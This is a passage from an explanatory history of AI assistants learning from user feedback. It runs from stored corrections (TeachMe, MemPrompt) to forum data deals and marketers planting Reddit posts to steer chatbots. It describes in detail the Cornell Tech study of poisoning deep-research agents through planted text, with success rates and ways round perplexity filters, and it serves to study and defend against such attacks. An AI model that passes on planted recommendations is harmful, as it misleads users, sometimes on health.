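Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, measured how much the filter helped with real ratings. By then users had shared more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. The researchers classed about 30 per cent of participants as hostile or abusive, using a rule they admit is fairly arbitrary. They then trained a *reward model*, which predicts whether people would call a reply good and so supplies a reward signal for training the chatbot. When trained on the public's unfiltered ratings, it was right 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing the ratings of suspicious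 users raised this to 82.0 per cent. Ratings from paid crowdworkers gave 88.8 per cent, even though there were only about 23,000 of them, compared with 94,000 from the public. Combining the two sets gave 89.2 per cent.

The filter improved results by 1.3 percentage points, far less than in the simulation, where half the users were trolls who lied in most of their ratings. On the real site, much of the feedback seemed genuine even in hostile conversations, so the filter had less to remove. Paying people to judge replies produced a larger gain.

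The same experiments reversed two of the self-feeding chatbot's results. Adding all the users' messages to the training of a smaller BlenderBot lowered the share of its replies that the reward model classed as good, from about 83 to 79 per cent. Training on the bot's own replies, with the reward model labelling which to imitate and which to avoid, raised the share to 90.4 per cent. This is probably because the bots had improved since the earlier work, while the messages people sent them had got worse. Crowdworkers rated 83.1 per cent of BlenderBot 3's messages good, but only 66.3 per cent of the public's.

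A reward model tends to overrate a bot trained to score well on it, so human ratings of the full-size model matter more. People judged 94.4 per cent of the replies of the new version, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, against 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. Learning from the public had improved the bot, though it took a lot of paid help. Meta also released the conversations and ratings to other researchers. It did not train BlenderBot 3x on the written answers to the bot's question, which had been the best material in 2019.

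### Corrections that leave the weights alone

BlenderBot 3x appeared ten months after BlenderBot 3. Two research systems from 2022 could use a correction as soon as the next question, because they stored it as text and retrieved it when it seemed relevant.

Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark built TeachMe at the Allen Institute for AI and described it in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022). The system gives a short argument with each answer. Before using a statement in an argument, it checks whether its model classifies the statement as true. A user who sees a wrong answer can therefore look in the argument for a false statement that the model classified as true.

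In the researchers' example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user objects that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe tries again with this fact and still answers yes, but its new argument shows the underlying mistake, the claim that magnets attract copper. The user marks this as false, and the third answer is correct. The memory now contains "A penny is made of copper" and "A magnet cannot attract copper".

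Later the user asks about a copper pan. TeachMe retrieves from memory up to five sentences that share words with the question. It gives them to the model as background and also has the model try an argument that begins with each one. It then chooses the answer whose argument scores highest. The sentence about copper leads to the right answer, though nobody has corrected the system about pans.

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) adds a system to GPT-3, a large OpenAI model, that corrects misunderstood questions rather than false beliefs. In one example, a user asks for a word similar to "good", and GPT-3 replies that the homophone of "good" is "wood". The reply includes GPT-3's interpretation of the question, so even a user who can't think of a synonym can see the mistake. The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and MemPrompt stores this explanation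 with the question. When the user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", MemPrompt finds the earlier question and adds its explanation to the new one, and GPT-3 answers "amazed".

On a set of such word questions, the share that GPT-3 understood correctly rose from 37 to 98 per cent. Filling the prompt with recent corrections, whether or not they were relevant, reached 80 per cent and cost about three times as much. On two sets of questions about whether an action was right or wrong, accuracy rose from 48.3 to 60.0 per cent and from 34.4 to 45.2 per cent. The word questions were an easy case because they asked for only five kinds of thing in various phrasings, so a few explanations could cover them all. The "users" were programs that supplied the right explanation from the dataset, so MemPrompt never received a bad correction.

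Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also tested TeachMe with simulated users. Its accuracy on 500 school science questions rose from 72.6 to 77.0 per cent after the simulated user supplied a key fact for each practice question TeachMe got wrong. Constructing arguments made these corrections possible but lowered the model's initial accuracy. The same model scored 75.2 per cent when it answered without constructing an argument, so the net gain was 1.8 points.

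Eight colleagues of the researchers then taught TeachMe in person. Each corrected it on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average, and its score on 26 other questions rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Across the eight users, 41 of the 208 test answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that were hard for TeachMe and that depended on the same five facts, so the result shows how much teaching can help when the test questions depend on the facts being taught.

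One stored correction fixed one of TeachMe's answers and broke another. A user had taught the system that "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate." This fixed a question about how some birds find locations, which TeachMe had previously answered with "eggs". The system also retrieved the sentence for a question about which creature uses gills to breathe water. It had correctly chosen salmon, with a bad argument for penguins scoring just below. The sentence had nothing to do with gills, but it changed the scores slightly, and TeachMe switched its answer to penguins. Because the correction was true, a validator checking for accuracy would not have rejected it.

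MemPrompt sometimes made subtler mistakes because the explanation it retrieved fitted only part of the case. One person described looking up a former girlfriend on Instagram and feeling great that she was less pretty than before. The system retrieved an explanation that the question was about looking at someone's social media, and GPT-3's output was that this was acceptable. The dataset labelled the question as being about judging people by their looks, and the behavior as bad. Poor retrieval contributed to about a third of the errors in a sample of cases that GPT-3 misinterpreted.

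A stricter search would prevent some of these errors but miss more of the corrections that do apply. TeachMe already missed many. In 54 per cent of a sample of its failures, the fact it needed was in the memory but the search didn't find it. Hazoom and colleagues later found much the same with plain support entries. In one test, accuracy dipped as the memory grew, because there were more distracting sentences to retrieve.

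Better search can't fix a correction that leaves out the conditions under which it holds. "A penny is made of copper" will mislead anyone who asks about a British penny minted since late 1992, which is copper-coated steel. The sentence needs a country and a date, just as the E-41 entry needs the words "with the unsealed connector".

Both systems served one user at a time, and Madaan and colleagues assumed that MemPrompt's user was honest. They warned that a hostile user could take control of a shared memory, and that sincere users might fill it with contradictory explanations. They saw the memory as a stopgap for the weeks or months between retrainings. But stored corrections remained in use, and by 2026 support companies were writing them for whole customer bases and coding agents were sharing them with one another.

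## Forum posts become sources, then targets for planted text, 2024 to 2026

MemPrompt relied on feedback from only one user, but in 2024 the largest AI companies began paying for access to public forums, where millions of strangers post. Forum posts help assistants answer questions that no manual covers, such as how to get out of an internet contract that is hard to cancel. Using these posts also lets anyone who can comment on a forum change what an assistant tells other people.

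### Two routes from a post to an answer

A post can reach an assistant through training. A developer copies a forum's archive and trains a model on it along with a great deal of other text. Each post changes the weights slightly, and the model's answers contain no link back to it. Deleting the post later has no effect on models already trained on it. One post among billions rarely matters much unless almost nothing else has been written on its subject.

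In live search, the assistant retrieves web pages when someone asks a question, so a single post can determine an answer within hours of being published. The assistant often links to the thread. If moderators delete the post, it stops affecting answers once the search engine updates its copy.

People often confuse text that a chatbot learned in training with text that it finds by searching. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above Google's search results) were repeating it, though Anthropic's Claude was not. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account, but its title names the wrong route. No company trains and releases a model in a day, so the chatbots almost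 certainly found the page by searching. The test was also easy, because no honest page ranked journalists this way and the search had nothing better to return.

### What a vote measures

Forums have a kind of vetting. Readers vote posts up or down, and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Search engines and AI developers can use these marks to pick out good posts. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), used them to train a model to recognise better answers. They scored each answer from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, like this:

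score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Suppose someone asks on such a site about fault E-41. Someone replies "Replace the sensor" within the hour, and the answer gets 15 upvotes, for a score of 4. A year later a technician posts an answer about the corroded connector, which gets three upvotes, for a score of 2. Even if the asker accepts the second answer, its score only rises to 3, and training would still favour the first.

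The first answer's lead may have little to do with its quality. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave a single upvote to randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site as soon as the comments appeared. That vote raised their final scores by 25 per cent on average. Because the comments were chosen at random, their quality can't explain the increase.

Most people who upvote a fix haven't tried it, and trying it may not reveal a security flaw. Chen, Fischer and colleagues compared 785 secure and 644 insecure Stack Overflow answers in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019). The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. The insecure answers also had about twice as many views, which may explain part of the gap. But insecure code usually works, so a programmer who tests it still has reason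 to upvote it.

An accepted answer is somewhat better evidence, since the asker has often tried it. But it shows only that one person, who didn't know the answer beforehand, was satisfied with the result on one machine at one time. A technician who replaces the sensor on Monday may accept the answer that evening and see E-41 again on Tuesday. A Eureka validator could have questioned the author about the repair, but a later reader of the forum sees only the tick that marks the answer as accepted.

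Upvotes can also be bought. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) calculates from one seller's advertised price that about 40 cents would buy enough upvotes to lift a planted post into the upvote range of posts that chatbots quote. This assumes Reddit doesn't remove the votes. Reddit revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*, but neither figure measures how many bought votes survive.

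### The archives go on sale

Reddit is a collection of forums, called subreddits, that volunteer moderators run. In February 2024 it gave Google structured access to its posts for training models and for showing Reddit more prominently in search results. It announced a deal with OpenAI in May. Fast Company Middle East reports that the Google deal is worth $60 million a year and cites an analyst's estimate that the OpenAI deal could bring in another $40 million to $50 million. In July Reddit changed the file that tells search engines what they may copy. According to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), this left Google as the only search engine able to show recent Reddit posts.

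Stack Overflow made similar agreements with Google in February and with OpenAI in May. Its contributors had published their answers under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a text if they credit the author. Some objected to the OpenAI deal and deleted or overwrote their most popular answers. Moderators restored the answers and suspended several protesters for a week, on the grounds that the answers were now a shared resource and that nobody can revoke the licence.

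OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would credit Stack Overflow. ChatGPT can do this when it finds an answer by searching, but a model's weights don't record whom each piece of information came from. Xerox's technicians had their names on their tips, but a forum contributor whose post is used in training normally gets neither credit nor payment.

The protest also exposed a conflict between keeping an archive whole and letting people withdraw what they wrote. Stack Overflow has good reason to stop an angry author from wiping out an answer that thousands rely on, but the same rules constrain an author who has found out that the answer is wrong. Authors can edit an accepted answer but can't delete it, and an edit doesn't change a model that has already trained on the old text.

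### Glue on pizza

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, a search for how to keep cheese from sliding off pizza returned advice to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The advice came from a Reddit post, about eleven years old, that Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* calls a joke.

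A search would easily find the post because it was about cheese sliding off pizza, which closely matched the question. It also gave a quantity, a brand and a reason (the glue would make the sauce tackier), the kind of details that make a technician's anecdote convincing. On Reddit, readers could tell from the poster's obscene username and the surrounding thread that it might be a joke. The overview left out both when it condensed the post into a sentence of advice.

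Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on 30 May that errors in AI Overviews mostly came from misinterpreting a question or a web page, or from a lack of good pages to draw on, rather than from making things up. She added that forums often offered authentic first-hand information but could also lead to unhelpful advice. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limiting user-generated content where it could mislead people, cutting back on satire and humour, and tightening the conditions for showing overviews on health questions.

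In June, Google's overviews suggested glue on pizza again. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider had baked and eaten a glue pizza for an article about the original mistake, and when people asked Google how much glue to use, the overview cited her article for the amount. A report about a mistake uses most of the same words as the mistake, so a search for one easily finds the other. A public correction can therefore end up cited in support of the false claim, which is one reason to put the right answer in the same sentence as the wrong one.

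Google kept using forums as sources, and between August 2024 and June 2025 its AI Overviews cited Reddit more than any other site, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. Much of what people want to know is only on Reddit, so excluding it would have made many answers worse.

An operator can reduce the risk by choosing which community text an assistant reads. The repair site iFixit did this with FixBot, an assistant it launched in December 2025 that draws on the site's own guides. Volunteers write the guides and edit one another's work, so people with repair experience could catch a joke about glue. This check is weaker than a validator's approval, because an editor may improve a guide's wording without trying the repair.

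### Companies plant their own recommendations

The glue comment was a joke, and no one profited when Google repeated it. But it showed that a Reddit comment could reach Google's users, and companies had already been using Reddit to promote their products. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes a service that posted automated product recommendations there. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the service gave as examples.

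Assistants made such posts more valuable, since a comment that few people read on Reddit could now turn up in answers to people who never visit the site. Marketers call the effort to influence these answers *generative engine optimisation* or *answer engine optimisation*. Some of it is ordinary publicity, such as a company answering questions under its own name, but planted text hides who is behind it. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports that by October 2025 Reddit was selling tools that help marketing teams decide where to place paid content.

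The best-documented campaign took place on r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs. In late May 2026 its moderators stopped accepting separate posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides (short chains of amino acids that people inject for reasons such as gaining muscle or losing weight) and moved both subjects into weekly threads. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the moderators' statement: "Companies are using us for AEO" (answer engine optimisation).

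The moderators told reporters that they could tolerate someone recommending a brand in a comment, but worried more about agencies that planned whole discussions. Someone would post a broad question that everyone had an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Real members would answer, and once the thread became popular, brand names would appear at useful points. These mentions were hard to spot because most of the thread was honest. The accounts used had months of harmless posts, and some belonged to real people whom the companies paid.

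In another thread, a supposed patient asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After people replied, the poster added a link to the app, "since people keep asking". The moderator who removed the thread believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments.

These campaigns are more serious than fake restaurant reviews because they involve health. Many of the peptides discussed on r/biohackers have never gone through a human trial, and the moderators had seen teenagers asking about compounds to make them taller. The moderators also worried about being too strict. "You don't want to become punitive to the people who aren't doing this maliciously," one told 404 Media, according to PPC Land.

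The moderators could see the posts but not the answers chatbots gave other people. Their account is good evidence that companies tried to influence assistants, but much weaker evidence that they succeeded. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the harm as having occurred. But software wrote that assessment from press coverage, so it doesn't count as a second source.

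### The Cornell Tech experiments

Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), at Cornell Tech, measured what happens when an assistant does retrieve a planted comment. Their paper, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studies *deep-research agents*, assistants that run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. They picked 230 starting questions and had a language model reword them into 4,334. From these they drew 11 topics at random, including antivirus software, brunch, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a Comcast internet contract, for a total of 176 questions. The starting questions came from subjects where people rely on forums and a dishonest recommendation could do harm, so the results don't describe web questions in general.

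When three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, were given the questions, between 16.7 and 23.4 per cent of the pages they retrieved were user-generated, and more than half of those came from Reddit. The same pages came up repeatedly. For questions about cancelling Comcast, STORM retrieved 48 user-generated pages at least twice each. A planted comment on one popular page could therefore affect answers to many differently worded questions.

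The researchers planted text using software that sat between the agent and the search engine, without posting anything on the real web. Whenever a search returned a page they had chosen, the software added a sentence promoting a product or business that didn't exist. In one run, it added a sentence promoting "Sol Azteca", an invented restaurant, to a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The agent's report then described Sol Azteca as highly recommended for authentic Mexican food and linked to the thread.

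In the main test, the researchers added about 13 words to the short preview that a search engine shows under a link. For each topic, they chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs. In a second test, they gave the agents full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
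|---|---|---|---|
| **13 words in the preview of one page** | | | |
| Agent retrieved the planted text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the product, all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named the product, when the agent had retrieved the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| **130 words at the end of full threads** | | | |
| Agent retrieved the planted text | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Report named the product, all reports | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |
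| Report named the product, when the agent had retrieved the text | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 per cent of reports cite the planted text. In the detailed results, those figures are the share of reports that named the product when the agent had retrieved the text. Across all reports, 22 to 37 per cent named it, which is still a lot for 13 words on one page. Planting the text across a whole subreddit raised STORM's rate to 51.4 per cent.

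The agents differed because they filter their reading differently. Co-STORM copied every preview it retrieved into its notes, so the planted text always got in. OmniThink kept only the three passages closest in meaning to each part of its report, which excluded some of the planted text. Because this filter checks only relevance, a marketer can get false claims past it by wording a comment like the question. Triedman told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that a short text very similar to the question could be particularly convincing to a model.

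Some subjects were harder to manipulate. When the agents had retrieved a planted recommendation for roadside assistance, it appeared in 67 per cent of Co-STORM's reports and all of STORM's. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were 30 per cent and zero. The researchers suspect that the model was more sceptical of an unknown coin than of an unknown towing company. Longer planted text also worked better. In the Comcast test, eight words got the product into 15 to 43 per cent of the reports that could have included it, while about 21 words got it into 100 per cent for Co-STORM, 89 per cent for STORM and 50 per cent for OmniThink.

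The researchers call their results conservative because they put the planted text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. In the preview test, though, their software gave the attacker an advantage by guaranteeing that the planted words appeared in the preview. On the real web, the search engine decides which part of a page to show. The test with full threads avoids this problem, and the product still appeared in 18 to 31 per cent of all reports.

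Both tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write the reports, and a stronger model might be harder to manipulate. The researchers also counted any report that named the product, even if the report didn't recommend it.

After a draft of the paper came out, the researchers heard that moderators of supplement forums were already dealing with such attacks. So they tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from real Reddit posts about supplements, after planting text about a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 21.5 per cent of the questions and named the compound in 10 per cent of its reports. It found the planted text less often than in the earlier tests because these questions varied more. This test is probably the best guide to what one campaign could achieve across a broad subject, and one report in ten is a worrying rate for something people might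 inject.

### Evidence from commercial assistants

The Cornell Tech researchers did not attack any commercial product, because that would have meant publishing false recommendations on the live web, which they considered unethical. The experiments therefore don't establish that 13 words are often enough to manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search, although 404 Media introduced the study as showing this.

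Triedman and colleagues could count only citations for OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products, because outsiders can see what a commercial agent cites but not everything it retrieves. User-generated pages made up 12.1 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's citations, and for one topic it cited the same YouTube video about cancelling a contract 19 times. OpenAI's product cited only three user-generated pages in 176 reports, though it may have read many more.

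The hot-dog test did reach commercial assistants, but it used a personal website and a subject with no competing sources. Other evidence comes from marketers. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands appear in AI answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's Reddit posts within a day. OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking AI citations, built four subreddits and filled them with artificial activity for 60 days. Tousseyn (2026), in *Reddit GEO in 2026*, counts 474 AI citations of the subreddits' 240 posts.

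Both companies profit from the belief that such campaigns work. OtterlyAI's account is more credible because the company was explaining how Reddit had shut down all four communities. However, a citation shows only that the assistant used the page, not that it repeated anything false.

### Detecting planted text

The simplest defence is to stop reading forums. Triedman and colleagues blocked eight large sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran Co-STORM again. The reports' average grade, given by a model on a five-point scale, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The abstract says that blocking degrades quality, but this drop is tiny. The researchers think such grades mostly reflect how well a report is written and barely register the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but confirming it would require graders who know the subjects. Blocking also misses pages on other sites that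 strangers can edit, such as software documentation.

Filtering out strange text didn't work. Some older attacks on retrieval used garbled strings of words, which a filter can catch by their high *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The planted recommendations had lower perplexity than ordinary forum posts because a language model had written them. A filter set to remove high-perplexity text would have removed real people's comments and kept the advertisements. Flagging low-perplexity text instead helped only a little. Given one planted and one ordinary preview, the best of three detectors would pick the planted one about two times in three, where guessing would be right half the time. Low perplexity will become an even weaker sign of planted text as more honest users post answers that an assistant wrote.

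The researchers also compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. These pairs were more alike than clean reports on different questions within a topic. This is a weak test, since reports on the same question should be alike. But an operator would not have a clean version to compare, and adding a single recommendation leaves the rest of a report intact.

A language model could read each forum passage and judge whether it looks like an advertisement. This would increase the three agents' model calls by 7 to 11 per cent, which is manageable. But an honest recommendation for a good restaurant can contain exactly the same words as an advertisement. Zhang made this point to 404 Media about human moderators, who can hardly forbid people to name restaurants they like.

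The difference is provenance, as it was for the sensor dealer with a dozen names. A forum's records show when an account opened, which other accounts vote for its posts and whether a dozen of them praise the same product, but an assistant that retrieves the thread usually receives only the text.

### Reddit, Google and OpenAI respond

Reddit does use such evidence. In July 2026 it said that its improved systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). It now uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour from the moment someone opens an account. Reddit also said that users were seeing 20 per cent less spam, compared with a year earlier according to The Star, or with the previous three months according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Reddit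 can count only the spam it recognises, and the people running the campaigns on r/biohackers tried hard to disguise theirs.

Since March 2026, Reddit has also required accounts it suspects are automated to prove that a person is behind them. Novaknown objects that no other accounts are checked. Checking everyone would make large networks of fake accounts more expensive, but honest users would lose some of the anonymity that lets them discuss illness or a bad employer. Companies could also still pay real people to post.

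Volunteer community moderators still made more than 52 per cent of all removals in the second half of 2025. Like Xerox's validators, they handle a growing load in their own time, and AI companies now depend on their judgment without employing them. Ahmed told Bloomberg that some of the posts ChatGPT cited had since disappeared from Reddit, and that the answer was to keep publishing new ones.

Reddit can also act on a large scale when it identifies a campaign. OtterlyAI controlled moderation in the four subreddits it ran, but Reddit removed all four for content manipulation, along with every post in them that assistants had been citing.

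Google changed its spam policy in May 2026 to cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search. A site that breaks the policy can lose its place in the results. This threatens a marketer's own website more than it threatens a marketer who comments on Reddit, since Google is unlikely to demote all of Reddit over a few comments. Courts may give Google a stronger incentive to keep planted text out of its AI answers. 404 Media reports that a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show.

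Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search's citations fell from an average of 3.83 per cent between 18 July and 7 August 2026 to 0.52 per cent between 14 and 17 August, according to figures from the tracking firm Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the company caused the drop by acting against planted posts. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions about the change, and Promptwatch could not rule out a problem with its data.

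Many outlets connected the fall to a change on 8 August in how ChatGPT words its background searches. Search Engine Journal doubts this in *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained*, and the dates give some support to that doubt, because the steepest drop came six days after the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these systems, looked for new instructions telling ChatGPT to avoid Reddit and found none. The marketing agency 97th Floor reports much smaller, gradual falls over the same period in Google's assistants, about 11 per cent in AI Overviews and 30 per cent in AI Mode, so the cause probably lay with ChatGPT rather than with Reddit.

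In a similar episode in September 2025, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10 per cent to around 2 per cent, according to Lawfare. Profound, another tracking firm, found a smaller decline, from 1.8 per cent in June to 1.2 per cent in October. Each firm uses its own sample of questions, and a sample full of shopping questions will turn up more Reddit threads than one about tax law. Their figures are more useful for showing when a change happened than for measuring how much people's answers depend on forums.

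After the August fall, ChatGPT still used Reddit heavily for some questions. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, recorded a case in which ChatGPT searched one subreddit and took six of its eight citations from there. The search covered the previous ten years, so it could have returned a post nearly as old as the glue joke was when Google repeated it.

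## Companies turn staff corrections into retrieval content, 2024 to 2026

Companies control their own manuals and help articles, unlike posts on public forums, and can ask their staff to correct them. From 2024 on, Adobe, Microsoft, Airbnb and Bosch published accounts of how they collect and use corrections and ratings. Nearly all the evidence comes from employees testing their own companies' systems, often on data that outsiders can't check.

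### Who gives feedback

Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, counted the feedback that early users at ten organisations gave the assistant Adobe offers with its customer-data platform. About 76 per cent of interactions received no feedback, 13 per cent received a negative rating and 11 per cent a positive one. Users at two of the organisations never gave any feedback. One person gave about 30 per cent of all the feedback, and so must have rated roughly 7 per cent of all interactions. If Adobe had simply followed the ratings, that person's job and habits would have shaped the assistant for everyone else.

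Microsoft's engineers gave feedback even less often, in 2.4 per cent of uses of an internal assistant for one database product and 4.4 per cent for a data-analysis product (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *FLAIR*).

Users can miss many of an assistant's errors, so a lack of complaints doesn't mean its answers were right. An early version of Adobe's assistant had an error rate above 50 per cent, yet surveys and feedback sessions suggested that users noticed far fewer. Maharaj and colleagues therefore rank answers that look right but are wrong as the most serious errors, above plainly wrong ones, because users don't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Adobe now has trained annotators label real conversations, with private data masked, and engineers who know the system study a sample of the errors. This labelling costs more than collecting thumbs-up ratings, but it also covers users who never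 give one.

### Editing the documents

The most direct way to use a correction is to rewrite the document that caused the mistake. Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024), in *STACKFEED*, automated this at Microsoft. Their method assumes that someone has already established that the documents are at fault, rather than the search or the model. It then looks for the version of the knowledge base that gives the highest average score on a set of practice questions:

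1. The assistant answers the practice questions, and an expert supplies the right answers, with comments on the wrong ones if they wish.
2. A language model called the critic explains each failure and picks out the retrieved documents that caused it.
3. The critic groups similar explanations and turns them into instructions for each document.
4. Each of those documents has its own editor, also a language model, which changes, adds or deletes passages.
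5. The assistant answers the questions again with the edited documents. The system tries several sets of edits, builds on those that score well and keeps the best version.

In one example, the assistant's programs in Pony, a rare programming language, failed to compile. The critic identified that a function for reading from a list can fail, and that the program has to allow for this with a question mark. It sent that explanation to the editor of the page about lists. In the pump example, the critic would trace the error to the manual's page on E-41, and the editor would add the connector to that page.

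Gupta and colleagues ran five tests. Two used rare programming languages with incomplete documentation, two used altered versions of well-known programming libraries, and one used news articles whose facts had changed. They compared STACKFEED with a simpler method in which each editor worked alone, without a shared critic.

| Test | Test questions | Original documents | Editors working alone | STACKFEED |
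|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring (language) | 39 | 30.8% | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| Pony (language) | 45 | 30.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| SciPy (altered library) | 98 | 52.0% | 53.4% | 59.4% |
| TensorFlow (altered library) | 26 | 28.9% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
| News | 60 | 26.3% | 28.8% | 37.3% |

The gains are consistent, but the tests are small. Six percentage points on the Ring test amount to two or three more correct answers. In the four programming tests, the feedback came from compiling and running the code, not from a human expert. This catches faulty code immediately, but there is no comparable check for advice about a pump.

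The edits often failed to fix the mistakes that had prompted them, even though the right answers were available. The practice questions for Ring and Pony were all ones the assistant had got wrong, and after the editing it answered only 9 to 10 per cent of them correctly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the search often failed to return the edited passages.

The news test exposed a different problem, which is that updating an article can spoil an accurate record of its day. For example, an editor might add a new king's coronation to an article about the old king's. A model that graded the edits for coherence gave edits like this 1 out of 5, the lowest score. Updating a manual can cause the same problem, because the old text may still be right for older machines.

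### Changing the ranking

FLAIR changes which documents the search returns without editing the documents themselves. It runs in Copilot DECO, an internal assistant that thousands of Microsoft engineers use for coding, debugging and handling outages.

When a user rates an answer, FLAIR stores the question, the documents the answer cited, and a rating from −1 to +1. Users rarely rate answers, so for each passage, a language model also writes five questions that the passage answers, and FLAIR stores these with a rating of +1.

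When a new question arrives, several searches, some by keyword and some by meaning, each return a ranked list of passages. FLAIR gives each passage a relevance score by adding up 1/(60 + rank) across the lists, so a passage that comes first in two lists scores 2/61, or about 0.033. It then calculates a second score, the vote, from the stored ratings:

similarity = 1 / (2 − cosine similarity)

vote = sum of (similarity × rating) / number of stored questions counted

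FLAIR compares the new question with stored ones and counts only those whose similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.75. It removes any passage with a negative vote, then sorts the rest by vote, breaking ties by relevance. If too few passages remain, it searches again more widely.

Suppose the manual's page on E-41 has two ratings from similar questions, a −1 with a similarity of 0.9 and a +1 with a similarity of 0.8. Its vote is (−0.9 + 0.8)/2, or −0.05, so FLAIR removes the page. The connector entry has one +1 with a similarity of 0.85, so its vote is 0.85 and FLAIR puts it first, however low it ranked in the original search.

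That is the right result for this pump, but the manual's page disappeared because of a nearly even split between two people. Users also rate answers, and a model can write a bad answer from a good document. The questions written by the language model offer some protection because they add positive votes. Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft also keep only the latest 6 or 18 user ratings for each document, depending on the product, so an unfair complaint drops out once enough newer ratings arrive.

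The test of FLAIR used 6,000 questions that a language model had written from the database product's documents. Two-thirds of the questions were repeats. After each question, a program gave five stars if the search had found the right document and one star if it hadn't. The table shows recall, the share of the right documents that the search returned.

| Method | Repeated questions | New questions |
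|---|---|---|
| Original search | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| User ratings only | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Model-written questions only | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| Both | 82.9% | 79.2% |

The simulated users rated every answer correctly, whereas the real users rated at most one in 20. For new questions, ratings alone also didn't increase how often the right document appeared in the first three results (39.8 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for the original search). The model-written questions raised that figure to 59.6 per cent without any help from users.

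The tests on engineers' real questions are weaker evidence of accuracy. For questions the assistant had already answered well, FLAIR put nearly all the right documents in the first three results, up from about 60 per cent, but it had already stored those questions with their ratings. For 228 questions with poor ratings, it returned almost entirely different documents the second time. Nobody had established which documents were right, so the new ones may have been no better. Several teams also learned from FLAIR's ranking changes which of their pages were outdated or incomplete.

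### Support staff label live cases

Airbnb got more feedback by making it part of the job. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe an assistant that drafts replies for the company's customer support staff, who are the "agents" of the title. For each case, the assistant shows two drafts, and the support worker makes four judgments:

1. Which draft is better, and by how much.
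2. Whether to use a draft, and why.
3. How relevant each retrieved document was.
4. What knowledge was missing, such as a policy or an unwritten practice that the worker relied on.

A human expert and a language model then compare these labels with what the worker told the customer. If a worker marked a document as irrelevant but based the reply on it, for instance, either the label or the reply must be wrong. Software filters out unreliable examples and uses the rest to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write the drafts. Each update takes weeks, compared with three months under Airbnb's previous method, in which people labelled old conversations in spreadsheets. Unlike STACKFEED and FLAIR, the new method changes the models' weights.

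In the pilot, 40 support workers labelled more than 5,000 cases. The table compares the original assistant with versions trained on each kind of label.

| Measure | Original | Labels from old conversations | Labels from live cases |
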